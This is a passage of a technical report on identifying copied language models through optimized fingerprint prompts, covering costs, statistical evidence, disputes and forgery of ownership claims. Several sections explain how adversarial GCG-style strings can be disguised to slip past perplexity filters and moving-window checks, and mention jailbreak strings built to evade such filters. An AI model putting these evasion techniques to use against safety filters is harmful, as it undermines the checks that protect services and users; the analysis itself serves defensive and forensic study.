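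Yang and colleagues also developed a method that adds up small signals without optimizing any prompts. It sends ordinary questions to the suspect model, then measures how probable each token of the replies is under the reference model and several unrelated models. A trained classifier predicts which of these models the suspect most resembles. Gubri and colleagues had rejected a simpler form of scoring that lacked this comparison with other models. The AUC was between 0.946 and 0.987 on three reasoning models and 1.000 on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.822, below the 0.875 obtained with random digits.

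Nobody appears to have tested LLMPrint and letter prompts on the same suspects, but both studies used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3 as reference models. With text alone, LLMPrint had an AUC of 0.980 for post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and 0.959 for those of Mistral-7B v0.3, while letter prompts had 0.944 and 1.000. Because the suspects were different, these figures do not show which method is more accurate. They do suggest that any accuracy advantage LLMPrint has is too small to obviously justify sending 30,000 queries instead of 20.

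### What the tests cost

A prompt for a small preference is quicker to optimize than one for a long target, but an owner needs more of these prompts. The table shows the reported time per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts in a set.

| Method | Reference model | Time per prompt | Prompts | Time for the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Qwen3-1.7B Base | 20 minutes | 20 | 7 hours |
| Wrong answers | Qwen3-1.7B Base | 26 minutes | 50 | 22 hours |
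| Random digits | Qwen3-1.7B Base | 131 minutes | 20 | 44 hours |
| LLMPrint | Llama-3-8B | 12 minutes | 300 | 60 hours |

LLMPrint ran on different hardware and a model more than four times as large, so its search probably takes less compute than it appears to from the table. On a newer Nvidia H200 processor, each prompt for GPT-OSS-20B took only about six minutes to find.

The owner runs the search only once but must send the queries every time they test a suspect. On the researchers' own hardware, LLMPrint took 14 seconds to check a model that reported its probabilities and 28 minutes to check one that returned only text. A commercial service would charge for all 30,000 queries and might limit how quickly the owner could send them. ZeroPrint takes only 44 seconds to prepare a fingerprint, but each check takes about 32 minutes. It therefore suits an owner who wants to test one suspect once,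 while letter prompts take less time per suspect as the number of suspects grows.

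## How easily a service can spot the prompts

A fingerprint prompt is useless if the service refuses to answer it, and most of these prompts are easy to recognize because no ordinary user would write them. When Gubri and colleagues searched for a string that makes Llama-2-7B-chat answer 798, they found this one:

`Therefore Seems{}-illon [ or ways ' Dest surrounded)!ikz burning}] rather '{ ([times {`

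The prefixes of Jin and colleagues, such as the one that begins "igoavenquestcionesTasksIND", look even less like language.

The search produces gibberish because its loss measures only how likely the target answer is, not whether the prompt is readable, and very few of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings are readable. GCG also changes one token at a time, and the token that most raises the target's probability rarely fits the words on either side of it.

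Some rules that designers added for other reasons make the strings even stranger. For example, TRAP bans number words, ProFLingo allows only word fragments, and RAFP uses improbable tokens.

### Measuring how strange a text is

A service does not need people to read its messages, because a language model can measure how improbable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text x of n tokens, it is

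PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, and dividing by n makes long and short texts comparable. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as in a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

If a model gives the four tokens of "the sun is up" probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. If "up" is replaced with `]{`, to which the model gives a probability of 1/16,384, the product falls to about one in a million. That one strange token raises the perplexity of the whole text eightfold, to 32.

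Papers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.4 for the first text and 3.5 for the second. Wang and colleagues measured the prompts of TRAP and ProFLingo with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found values mostly between 7 and 10, or perplexities of about 1,100 to 22,000. A service can score prompts with a different model from the one that answers users, so the check can take little compute.

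A service can use the measure as a filter by refusing any message that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more fingerprint prompts but also refuses more ordinary messages. If a service handles a million messages a day and sets the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary messages pass, it will refuse about 1,000 legitimate ones a day. If only 99% pass, it will refuse about 10,000.

How much this trade-off hurts the service depends on how much optimized fingerprint prompts and ordinary user messages overlap in perplexity. A 2025 study found that a perplexity check separates the two almost perfectly. Gubri and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such a filter could defend against their method.

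A service may also run the filter for reasons unrelated to fingerprints. Alon and Kamfonas proposed perplexity checks in 2023 to detect attacks on language models, including the jailbreak strings that GCG produces. An honest service with this protection would refuse many fingerprint prompts too, so a refusal does not suggest that the service is trying to evade fingerprinting.

### Rewarding readable strings

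The most direct reply is to make the search prefer readable text. Gubri and colleagues suggest adding a perplexity penalty to the loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl.

L_target is the original loss for the target answer, and L_ppl is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity under the reference model. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much readability counts.

In an invented example, one string gives the target a probability of 93% and has a log perplexity of 8, while another gives it 61% and has a log perplexity of 5. With α = 0.1, their total losses are 0.86 and 0.95, so the search selects the first string. With α = 0.2, the losses are 1.66 and 1.40, so it selects the second. Doubling the weight lowers the perplexity from about 3,000 to about 150, but the owner gets a much less reliable target answer.

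Gubri and colleagues did not test the penalty, so they report no perplexity or hit rate for prompts made with it. They cite Jain and colleagues, who in 2023 used the same kind of penalty to find jailbreak strings that passed a perplexity filter. The penalty may not work as well for fingerprint prompts, which have a harder target to reach and cannot use number words.

The penalty might also make the prompts less specific to one model. Gubri and colleagues attribute this specificity to fragile correlations that exist in only one model. Ordinary words have much the same meaning across models, so a string that relies on them may also influence unrelated models. An owner who tried the penalty would have to measure false hits again.

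Whether a service spots a prompt also depends on which model it uses to measure perplexity. The penalty lowers perplexity under the reference model, but the same prompt may still have high perplexity under a different one.

### Optimized tokens in a table

SRAF changes the text around the optimized tokens and keeps the loss the same. Wang and colleagues put 64 optimized tokens into a Markdown table, a plain-text table that marks its columns with vertical bars. The default table has eight cells with eight tokens each, and the search cannot change the bars or the headers. They reason that training data contains many tables, so odd text is less surprising in a cell than at the end of a sentence.

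The six designs tested used strings optimized on Llama-2-7B and a version fine-tuned on financial text. The five-model average in the table includes both models. The last column, calculated for this report, covers only the three models not used in the search: Vicuna, WizardMath and a Chinese version.

| Layout | Headers | Perplexity | Average hit rate, five models | Average hit rate, three models outside the search |
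|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | Meaningful | 438 | 63% | 41% |
| 2 × 4 | Generic (the default) | 474 | 62% | 41% |
| 4 × 2 | Generic | 506 | 61% | 39% |
| 2 × 4 | Random | 562 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 × 8 | Generic | 612 | 60% | 39% |
| 8 × 1 | Generic | 735 | 59% | 37% |

The design of the table affects the perplexity much more than the hit rate, so an owner can choose the most natural-looking one with almost no loss in hit rate. But the experiment does not show how much the table itself lowers the hit rate, because every design has one. The nearest comparison is with the original ProFLingo strings, which averaged 59% on six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 with the full joint search, against 34% for SRAF strings. The table may account for only part of that gap, because the two searches differ in other ways.

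Wang and colleagues conclude that their prompts are statistically indistinguishable from natural language, because the prompts' log perplexities largely overlap with those of the plain questions. The default design's perplexity of 474 has a logarithm of 6.2, only slightly below the range of 7 to 10 for the older methods. The overlap may be due more to the plain questions, which are very short, than to the prompts. Short texts can have a high perplexity because the model has little context from which to predict the first words.

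It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the table. The comparison includes 64-token strings optimized on one model, and their log perplexities were also between 7 and 10. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues describe such strings as filling the same table. If the strings in this comparison filled it too, the table alone cannot explain the improvement.

Averaging alone could produce a similar drop. Suppose the 64 optimized tokens have an average log perplexity of 9, and the table adds 30 predictable tokens, such as bars and headers, with an average of 1. The optimized tokens are as unpredictable as before, but the average over all 94 tokens is 6.4, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 630 instead of 8,100.

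### Averages and moving windows

A filter can avoid this dilution by computing perplexity over a short window that moves through the message and using the highest value. A strange passage then stands out however much ordinary text surrounds it.

This is why it matters where the owner puts the optimized tokens. For example, a message might have 80 ordinary tokens with an average log perplexity of 3 and 20 optimized tokens with an average of 9. For simplicity, suppose that moving a token does not change its probability.

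| Arrangement of the 20 optimized tokens | Perplexity of the whole message | Highest perplexity in a 10-token window |
|---|---|---|
| One string | 67 | 8,100 |
| Four groups of five | 67 | 400 |
| Eight groups of two or three | 67 | 120 |

The whole-message figure is the same in every row and would not raise suspicion. The window detects the single string easily but the small groups much less reliably. A shorter window would detect those too, but it would also flag more ordinary text, because a surname or a product code can make three or four tokens look very improbable.

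A moving-window check would probably detect SRAF's prompts, since each cell contains eight optimized tokens in a row. Wang and colleagues don't report testing SRAF against one.

### Spreading the tokens through the question

Wu and colleagues considered windows when they disguised their multiple-choice prompts. In their NaturalCarrier variant, short phrases such as "note this clue:" introduce pieces of the optimized text. Two other variants, TCF-S4 and TCF-S8, spread the pieces over four or eight places in the question.

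One example asks which type of mineral varies in colour. In the original version, the question follows fragments that include "Interior Haskell" and "TypeSpecifier". In the four-part version, the line after the question reads "use this short hint: imgumber", and similar lines appear among the answer options.

Wu and colleagues measured perplexity both over the whole message and in windows. They report that the four-part and eight-part versions had the lowest perplexity of the methods they compared, and a higher AUC than ZeroPrint, which uses ordinary text. The paper plots these results without stating the values, so readers can't tell exactly how much AUC is lost by disguising the prompts.

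After fine-tuning against the leaked half of the prompts, the model still gave the target answer for at least 70% of the other four-part prompts and at least 80% of the other eight-part ones, so spreading the tokens out does not seem to weaken the prompts much.

The added phrases could also give away the target answer. One line in the four-part example reads "focus on this cue: A among pur", and A is one of the possible answers. If A was the target, any model could follow the hint. The paper does not give the target for this example, but the high AUC suggests that such hints were too rare to ruin the test. An owner who uses these variants should still check the inserted text for answer letters.

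### Signs other than perplexity

A prompt with low perplexity can still look unusual. Wu and colleagues list several measurable signs, including repeated phrases, the share of broken word fragments, and the perplexity of the inserted pieces alone. Their eight-part example uses the phrase "keep this relation in mind:" three times in one question about minerals.

Wu and colleagues also compared the prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a separate model uses to represent a text's content. The embeddings of the four-part and eight-part prompts remained clearly shifted away from those of the plain questions, while some of the other variants came closer. They accept that perplexity is therefore their main evidence that the prompts look natural.

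The evidence for the stealth of SRAF and the spread-out prompts is weak because it comes mostly from measures the prompts were designed to satisfy. Wang and colleagues tested SRAF only with whole-message perplexity, which the table is meant to reduce, and never counted how many prompts a filter with a threshold would stop. Wu and colleagues added the moving window, but they had designed their variants with that measure in mind too. The difference was still visible when they looked at a feature they had not designed the prompts around.

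A person reading the service's logs would also notice oddities that these measures miss, such as a question about where the sun rises next to a table of unrelated word fragments. That combination makes little sense, whatever the prompt's perplexity.

### LLMPrint with detectors in place

LLMPrint's designers did not try to disguise their prompts, but they tested them against two detectors in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. The first, DataSentinel, uses a fine-tuned Mistral-7B to recognize prompt injection, which is text that makes a model carry out a task other than the intended one. The second measures perplexity with GPT-2. For each detector, the researchers removed the prompts it stopped, then used the rest to run the fingerprinting test on models derived from Llama-3-8B.

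| Detector | Prompts that pass | Post-trained, with probabilities | Post-trained, text only | Quantized, with probabilities | Quantized, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.6% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| DataSentinel | 95.0% | 95.6% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Perplexity | 80.7% | 94.4% | 92.2% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

The perplexity filter stopped about 58 of the 300 prompts, yet the test missed only one more of the 90 post-trained models when it had access to probabilities, and two more when it had only text. The false positive rate stayed at zero. The paper's summary that detection remains above 92% is true only of post-trained models, since the rates for quantized models were below 92% even without a filter.

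The small loss shows an advantage of combining many weak signals. An owner with 242 of 300 prompts still usable can run the test, but an owner who relies on one random-digit prompt learns nothing if the service refuses it.

DataSentinel's result is less informative because LLMPrint's prompts hardly resemble the injected instructions it is designed to detect. Those instructions are typically hidden in a document or web page and conflict with what the user wants, whereas LLMPrint's prompts come from the user and openly ask for a random word.

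The perplexity result depends heavily on a lenient threshold. The researchers set it at the 99.9th percentile of perplexity among 1,000 questions from the MMLU exam, so the one or two questions with the highest perplexity largely determined it. Exam questions can contain formulas, chemical names and lists of numbers, which have high perplexity. A service whose customers write ordinary sentences could set a much lower threshold and still refuse very few of their prompts.

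This may also explain why so many prompts passed in the LLMPrint experiment when the 2025 study found an almost perfect separation. The experiment used a single threshold, and a lower one might have stopped most of the prompts, leaving the test with far fewer signals to combine. In the paper's experiments without a detector, detection kept improving until about 300 prompts.

### What strict filtering costs the service

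Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, accept that a company could detect their prompts by perplexity, but argue that a strict filter also affects legitimate use. Their threat model assumes a company that wants to profit from the copied model, and such a company has little interest in making its product worse.

The argument against refusing high-perplexity prompts is strongest for a service with varied users. Programmers paste in error messages and fragments of code, chemists write formulas, and many people mix languages or make typing errors. A scoring model trained mostly on English may also give a high perplexity to normal text in other languages. A general-purpose assistant that refused such text would lose customers.

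A service with a narrow purpose, such as a shopping assistant that receives short questions in English, could use a strict filter and block few genuine customers, because almost none of them would send anything like a fingerprint prompt. The near-perfect separation found in 2025 suggests that some broader services could also choose a threshold that stops most of these prompts and inconveniences few people.

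RAFP's own prompts are in a particularly difficult position. Tsai and colleagues call a prompt rare if its average log-probability per token,

s(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

falls below a chosen limit. This is the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, so PPL(x) = e^(−s(x)). A rare prompt is therefore, by definition, one with high perplexity under the reference model. The method relies on this rarity to protect the prompt from fine-tuning, so an owner who made the prompt more natural would also weaken the stated reason for expecting it to last.

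Tsai and colleagues also recommend keeping the prompts secret until the owner has to prove ownership. Secrecy prevents a company from blocking a list of known prompts, but a perplexity filter needs no such list and can stop a prompt the first time the owner sends it.

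## Querying the suspect and weighing a match

The owner sends the finished prompts to the suspect service and counts the target answers. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the reference model and other models give those answers, and on how likely it was beforehand that the service ran the reference model. Settling these numbers before seeing the replies makes it harder for the owner to pick ones that fit the suspicion.

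1. Choose the prompts and write down the target answers, the number of times to send each prompt, and the rule for scoring replies, including refusals.
2. Send the prompts to the reference model under several system prompts, and to a range of unrelated models. For a lineage check, add some known derived models.
3. Use these hit rates to set a passing score, and record it with a date.
4. Send each prompt to the suspect in a new conversation, so that earlier replies cannot affect later ones, and save every reply in full.
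5. Apply the scoring rule, and report the hits, misses and invalid replies together with the rates of the comparison models.

The passing score is the hardest of these choices. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways for a judge to set one: use the highest score of any unrelated model, the lowest score of any copy, or the average over both groups. For the wrong-answer prompts built on Llama-2-7B, these rules give 4%, 18% and 21%. Liu and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers, consider the average the most sensible choice, but here a 21% threshold would miss Llama-2-7B-chat, a real derivative that scored 18%. A 4% threshold would flag that model, but also any unrelated model slightly easier to mislead than the eight tested. Jin and colleagues call a definitive threshold impractical and compare scores instead. That works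 for an investigation, but an accused company could fairly object that no score was set that would have cleared it.

### One matching number

Suppose that 1,000 services are under suspicion and exactly one runs Llama-2-7B-chat. The owner sends each service one prompt with a four-digit target. At the rates Gubri and colleagues reported, the service running Llama-2-7B-chat gives the target answer 95.2% of the time, and each of the others gives it 0.20% of the time. The owner can expect 0.95 true matches and 2.0 false ones, so a service that gives the target answer is the right one only about 32% of the time.

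The same calculation works for a single suspect. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and a hit multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(hit | reference model) / P(hit | other model).

Here the ratio is 0.952/0.002 = 476. A prior probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. One hit raises those odds to 476 to 999, a probability of 32%. A second independent hit multiplies the odds by 476 again, to about 227 to 1, or 99.6%. If a leaked label or a tip had already raised the prior probability to 50%, one hit would raise it to 99.8%.

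The owner and the accused will usually disagree about the prior but can still agree on the likelihood ratio, so a report can give the ratio and let each reader apply their own prior.

The ratio depends on which other models are plausible. Guanaco-7B gave the target for 1.0% of these prompts, five times the reported rate. If the other 999 services all ran Guanaco-7B, one hit would raise the probability to only 9% and two hits to 90%. The second hit has to come from a different prompt, because a prompt that draws a false hit from a model once may do so every time.

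### Nine hits in fifty

With a list of prompts, the owner can ask how often an unrelated model would do at least as well as the suspect. If such a model gives each target with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of nine or more hits in 50 is

P(X ≥ 9) = Σₖ₌₉⁵⁰ C(50, k) · rᵏ · (1 − r)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 50. Nine hits is the score of Llama-2-7B-chat on the wrong-answer prompts.

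| Hit rate of unrelated models | Chance of nine or more hits |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.00015 |
| 8% | 0.017 |
| 12% | 0.14 |
| 16% | 0.41 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Raising it from 4% to 8% makes an accidental score of nine more than 100 times as likely. The highest rate Jin and colleagues measured on an unrelated model was 4% with their own prompts and 16% with ordinary GCG prompts, so nine hits could be strong evidence at the first rate and almost none at the second. With the GCG prompts, Llama-2-7B-chat gave 11 target answers, and a model with a 16% rate would give at least that many about 17% of the time.

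The figure of 0.00015 is the probability of a score at least this high if the suspect is unrelated, not the probability that the suspect is unrelated given the score. To estimate the second probability, the owner has to compare how well both explanations predict exactly nine hits. If derived models have a hit rate of 18%, the assumption most favourable to the owner, they produce nine hits 14.5% of the time. Unrelated models with a 4% hit rate do so 0.012% of the time. The ratio is about 1,180, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that the suspect is derived to 54%. If unrelated models have a 16% hit rate, the ratio is only 1.07 and the score barely changes that prior.

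### How many prompts are enough

Wu and colleagues give a bound that links the number of prompts to the risk of error. Let g be the gap between the expected hit rates of derived and unrelated models, and put the passing score halfway between them. A model then lands on the wrong side only if its score strays from its expected value by at least g/2. For n independent prompts, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays, gives

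P(error) ≤ exp(−n · g²/2).

This applies both to missing a derived model and to accusing an unrelated one. For an error of at most 1%, the owner needs

n ≥ 2 · ln(100) / g² ≈ 9.21 / g².

With letter prompts built on Qwen3-1.7B Instruct, derived models gave the target answer 68% of the time on average, and unrelated models 10%. With a gap of 58 percentage points, 28 prompts are enough to keep the error below 1%. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 45% and 29%, and the gap of 16.5 points requires about 340 prompts. With the 20 prompts that Wu and colleagues used, the error is at most 3.5% for Qwen, but the bound for Llama is 76%, which is too weak to be useful.

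Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so these numbers are somewhat pessimistic. A normal approximation with the measured rates gives about 14 and 200 prompts. A larger problem is that the bound holds only if every derived model's expected rate is at least as high as the assumed rate, and the assumed rates are averages. For Llama-3-8B, one derived model scored below several unrelated ones. Using more prompts would give a more precise estimate of each model's rate, but it wouldn't separate derived models from unrelated ones if their true rates overlap.

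### What breaks the arithmetic

All three calculations multiply probabilities as if each prompt were a fresh trial. In reality, prompts built on one model with one template tend to succeed or fail together. A system prompt that forbids short answers, for example, can spoil the whole set. If the results of any two prompts have an average correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

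independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 20 prompts are worth about 10, and 340 are worth about 19. However many the owner adds, they never amount to more than 20.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole blocks of prompts. The owner repeatedly draws subjects or target letters at random, with replacement, and recalculates the hit rate from all the prompts in the drawn groups to see how much the rate varies. With four subjects the estimate will be rough, but it will usually show more uncertainty than a calculation that treats the 20 questions as independent.

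A small comparison pool limits the evidence in another way. If the suspect is unrelated to the owner's model and no different in kind from the m unrelated models in the pool, each of the m + 1 models is equally likely to score highest, so the suspect will do so with probability 1/(m + 1). That is 11% for the eight unrelated models of Jin and colleagues and 17% for the five of Tsai and colleagues. An owner relying on the ranking alone would need 99 unrelated models to reduce this risk to 1%. A score of nine against a previous maximum of two is stronger evidence than the ranking alone, but how much stronger depends on how widely the scores of untested models vary.

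The suspect may also be unlike any model in the pool. Mistral-7B v0.2 gave the target answer to 70% of the prompts optimized on version 0.1. Suppose an owner wanted to know which version a service was running but left v0.2 out of the pool. If the service ran v0.2, it would score 35 out of 50 against a maximum of two in the pool, and the owner would wrongly conclude that it ran version 0.1. The pool therefore needs the models most likely to be confused with the reference model, including other versions and models from the same developer. For an identity check, it also needs fine-tuned descendants, because some of them give every target answer.

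Choices made after seeing the replies also distort the error rate. An owner might count "North-east" as "north", drop the prompts that drew refusals, or try another kind of prompt when one fails. Five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false accusation, have a 23% risk of producing at least one, so an owner who runs all five and reports only the one that found a match understates the risk.

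### What a miss proves

Under the conditions of the four-digit example, a miss would be good evidence that the suspect is not the reference model. The reference model misses 4.8% of the time and other models 99.8%, so a single miss divides the odds that the two are the same by about 21, which lowers a probability of 50% to 4.6%.

But those conditions include a system prompt under which the string works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a service running the model uses a system prompt or filter that blocks every fingerprint prompt. One miss then lowers a 50% suspicion only to 25%, and ten in a row lower it to 23%. After the first miss, if the service does run the model, something is probably blocking the prompts, and further misses cannot rule that out.

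The owner can learn more by sending the same questions without the optimized strings. If the service refuses to give random numbers even then, its failure to give the target is not evidence about which model it runs. If it gives random numbers without the strings but refuses with them, a filter is the likely cause. If it responds to a string with an ordinary-looking number other than the target, that is better evidence of a different model, although an unfamiliar system prompt could still explain it.

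In a lineage check, how much a score of zero shows depends on how much the suspect may have changed. A derived model with a hit rate of 18% would miss all 50 targets in only about one in 20,000 tests. One with a hit rate of 6%, like CodeLlama, would miss them all in 4.5% of tests. A score of zero is therefore evidence against a lightly altered copy that answers normally, but it does little to rule out one that has had heavy further training.

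### Claiming an innocent model

A dishonest company could fake a match. The search that finds a prompt for the owner's model works just as well on any other model whose weights are available. The company could download a rival's open model, run GCG until the model answers 4713, and present the prompt as proof that the rival copied its work. Nothing in the prompt or the reply shows which model the search used.

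A forger may not need the model's weights. They can ask a service for four random digits, add some gibberish to the prompt, see that it reliably replies 8273, and claim that 8273 was the target all along. Tsai and colleagues calculate a tiny probability of a chance match for their fingerprints, but that figure applies only if the forger guesses the reply without querying the model first.

A judge could ask the accuser to show that their own model gives the same answer. This is a weak safeguard because the accuser can fine-tune their model on the forged prompt and answer. They can also search for a string that works on both models, as Gubri and colleagues did with Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B.

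*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same danger for implanted fingerprints and proposes that publishers register their keys with a trusted third party. This party would reject generic keys, and users could treat a claim by an unregistered publisher as forged.

### Hashes published in advance

An owner can prove that a prompt existed by a certain date without revealing it at the time. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and there is no known practical way to find another text with that hash. In the scheme of Tsai and colleagues, the owner publishes hashes of the prompts and answers on a public, timestamped platform before releasing the model. In a dispute, the owner reveals a prompt and its answer, and anyone can recompute the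 hash and check the date.

Publishing a dated hash stops the forgeries described above if the hash predates the innocent model. A forger cannot optimize a prompt on weights that do not exist yet or copy the reply of a service that has not opened. This condition is a problem for found prompts. Their main advantage over implanted ones is that the owner can search for them after a leak, but a hash published after the suspect model appeared does not show that the prompt came from the owner's model.

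Even an early hash does not show how many other hashes the claimant published. Someone could publish 10,000 hashes for a single prompt, one for each possible four-digit answer, and later reveal only the one that matches. A sound commitment therefore uses one hash to cover the whole set of prompts, the scoring rule and the passing score, and the owner reveals every prompt in the set.

The scoring rule matters as much as the prompts. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) implant an owner's name in a model as a pattern of answers to 192 ordinary two-choice questions. A secret key determines which answer to each question counts as 0 and which as 1. A claimant who could choose the key after querying a model could relabel its answers to spell any name, so the owner has to commit to the name and the key before release. Letter prompts have the same weakness unless the commitment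 includes the target letters.

An early hash also doesn't show how specific the prompt is to one model. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues studied, a judge checks that the accuser's model and the suspect both give the recorded answers, that the commitment is valid, and that it came first. They defeated this check by preparing inputs that produce the recorded answers on many models, including models trained later. The false claims succeeded against all the ownership schemes they tested, including on Amazon's Rekognition image service.

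In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the opposite approach on tests that compare two image classifiers' outputs. They altered images to make them unusually easy, so that unrelated models all gave the same confident answers. With one method, the average distance between the source model and unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies.

Their remedy is to fix a target in advance, a 256-bit picture of a file and a pen, and optimize the test images until the model's outputs reproduce it. They set the threshold for a match with a binomial calculation. A model that guessed every bit would get 80 or fewer wrong less than once in a billion attempts, so a suspect with up to 80 errors counts as a match. The test identified every copy and flagged none of the unrelated models in 144 comparisons. The researchers also tried to forge matches by including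 unrelated models in the optimization, but the error rates on such models hardly changed.

Most of the prompts for language models already have a fixed target, so they share some of this protection. But a four-digit number carries only about 13 bits, and a language model can follow instructions hidden in the prompt, which an image classifier cannot. A forger could leave out the filters that remove hints and disguise the words "answer 4713" as gibberish. Duan and colleagues showed that even models not used in the search can read such text. The prompt could then have a genuine early date and still work on models trained later.

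Trying the prompt on unrelated models would expose the hint, because they would answer 4713 too. Tsai and colleagues include such a check in their procedure. The check protects the accused only if someone other than the claimant chooses the models, since a forger would pick ones on which the hint fails.

Tsai and colleagues also describe an attack that gives a false claimant the earlier date. An attacker posts a trigger and its answer on a public website and publishes their hash. A developer collects the page as training data, and the new model learns the answer. After the release, the attacker reveals a fingerprint that is older than any the developer could have found in the finished model. The researchers simulated this by fine-tuning a model on one such pair until it always gave the answer. Longer fingerprints took more training steps, but even a length of 54 took fairly few. They advise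 developers to use long fingerprints and to remove repeated text from their training data. A rule that the earliest hash wins would still favour the attacker, so a judge would also need evidence of where the claimant's prompt came from, such as an equally early commitment to the weights of the model used in the search.

### Answers derived from the questions

A claimant who cannot choose the answers has less room to cheat. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use a hash function to select them. The owner writes k questions and a list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt", then hashes each question together with the full set of questions and the full list of replies. The last byte of each hash, a number from 0 to 255, determines the reply to that question. Changing any question changes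 every hash, so nobody can adjust one question-reply pair and keep the rest.

The owner then fine-tunes the model to give these replies. With ten questions, two correct replies are enough to establish ownership. Russinovich and colleagues assume that a fingerprinted model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and an unrelated model 0.1% of the time. Under these assumptions, the test correctly identifies more than 99.99% of fingerprinted models and wrongly flags about 1 in 22,000 unrelated ones.

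They put the chance of guessing all k replies at a negligible (1/256)ᵏ, but they require only two of ten to match. Suppose a forger collects an innocent model's replies to ten questions and includes them in the list of 256. Each reordering of the list assigns new replies to the questions, and about 0.07% of reorderings produce at least two matches. The forger would need around 1,500 reorderings on average, which would take a laptop well under a second. The scheme therefore still needs either a dated commitment to the questions and the list or a much higher passing score.

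Chain & Hash is also hard to apply to prompts found by a search. If the hash covered the optimized string, every token swap would change the target, so the search could never converge. If it covered only the plain question, the owner could no longer choose a convenient number, but a forger with an innocent model's weights could still search for a string that produces the assigned one. Deriving the answer from a hash prevents the trick with 10,000 hashes, but only an early date rules out this kind of forgery.

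When two parties both show a valid fingerprint, Russinovich and colleagues give priority to the one whose fingerprint is present in the earliest public version. If one company fine-tunes another's model and a third company copies the result, the original developer can show that its fingerprint was already in the fine-tuned model. The same reasoning helps with found prompts, but a prompt that works on two models does not show which came first, so the judge also needs their release dates.

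### The cost of revealing prompts

To convince anyone else, the owner has to reveal the prompts. Jin and colleagues consider this harmless because the owner can search for new ones, and they are right about private monitoring. In a dispute, however, the hash of a replacement prompt has a later date, and it can't rule out forgery if the suspect model was already on the market by then.

An owner who expects several disputes could prepare by making many prompts before release, dividing them into batches, and publishing a separate hash for each batch. Each dispute would then use up one batch. At the 1.5 hours per prompt that Jin and colleagues needed, ten batches of 50 would take 750 hours on a single processor. An accused company that trained its model against one batch would probably not make the others ineffective, since half of Wu and colleagues' prompts kept much of their effect after fine-tuning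 on the other half.

The owner also reveals the prompts by sending them. A service can log every message, and a string of odd fragments is easy to find. The operator does not know the target answer, but it can see the model's reply and could change it before a formal test. It is safer to use one batch of prompts for the first private check and keep another for a test supervised by a neutral expert. The expert could receive the prompts in confidence, confirm that their hash matches, and query the service without the accused company knowing when.

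### Use in a dispute

No public court ruling appears to have depended on a fingerprint prompt. In the cases of miqu and Composer 2, the companies confirmed the model's origin themselves, so nobody had to prove it from the replies. Shao and colleagues' procedure relies on a trusted verifier who registers models and settles competing claims, but they note that no mature legal provisions exist for such a role.

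A court would have to decide much of what the papers assume, including who chooses the comparison models, what error rate is acceptable and whether an expert can repeat the test. Repeating it may be difficult because a service can change its model or system prompt overnight. Complete logs of the original replies would help, but the accused could dispute their authenticity unless an independent person had collected them.

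A match may be most useful for justifying a request to inspect the suspect model's weights. The owner would then need enough evidence to make the suspicion credible, and comparing the models directly could settle whether one was copied far more reliably. Two independent four-digit hits would be a strong basis for such a request if the prompts had an early date and had not elicited their target answers from unrelated models. A score of nine out of 50 would be weaker, because the accused could point out that its meaning depends heavily on the choice of comparison models.
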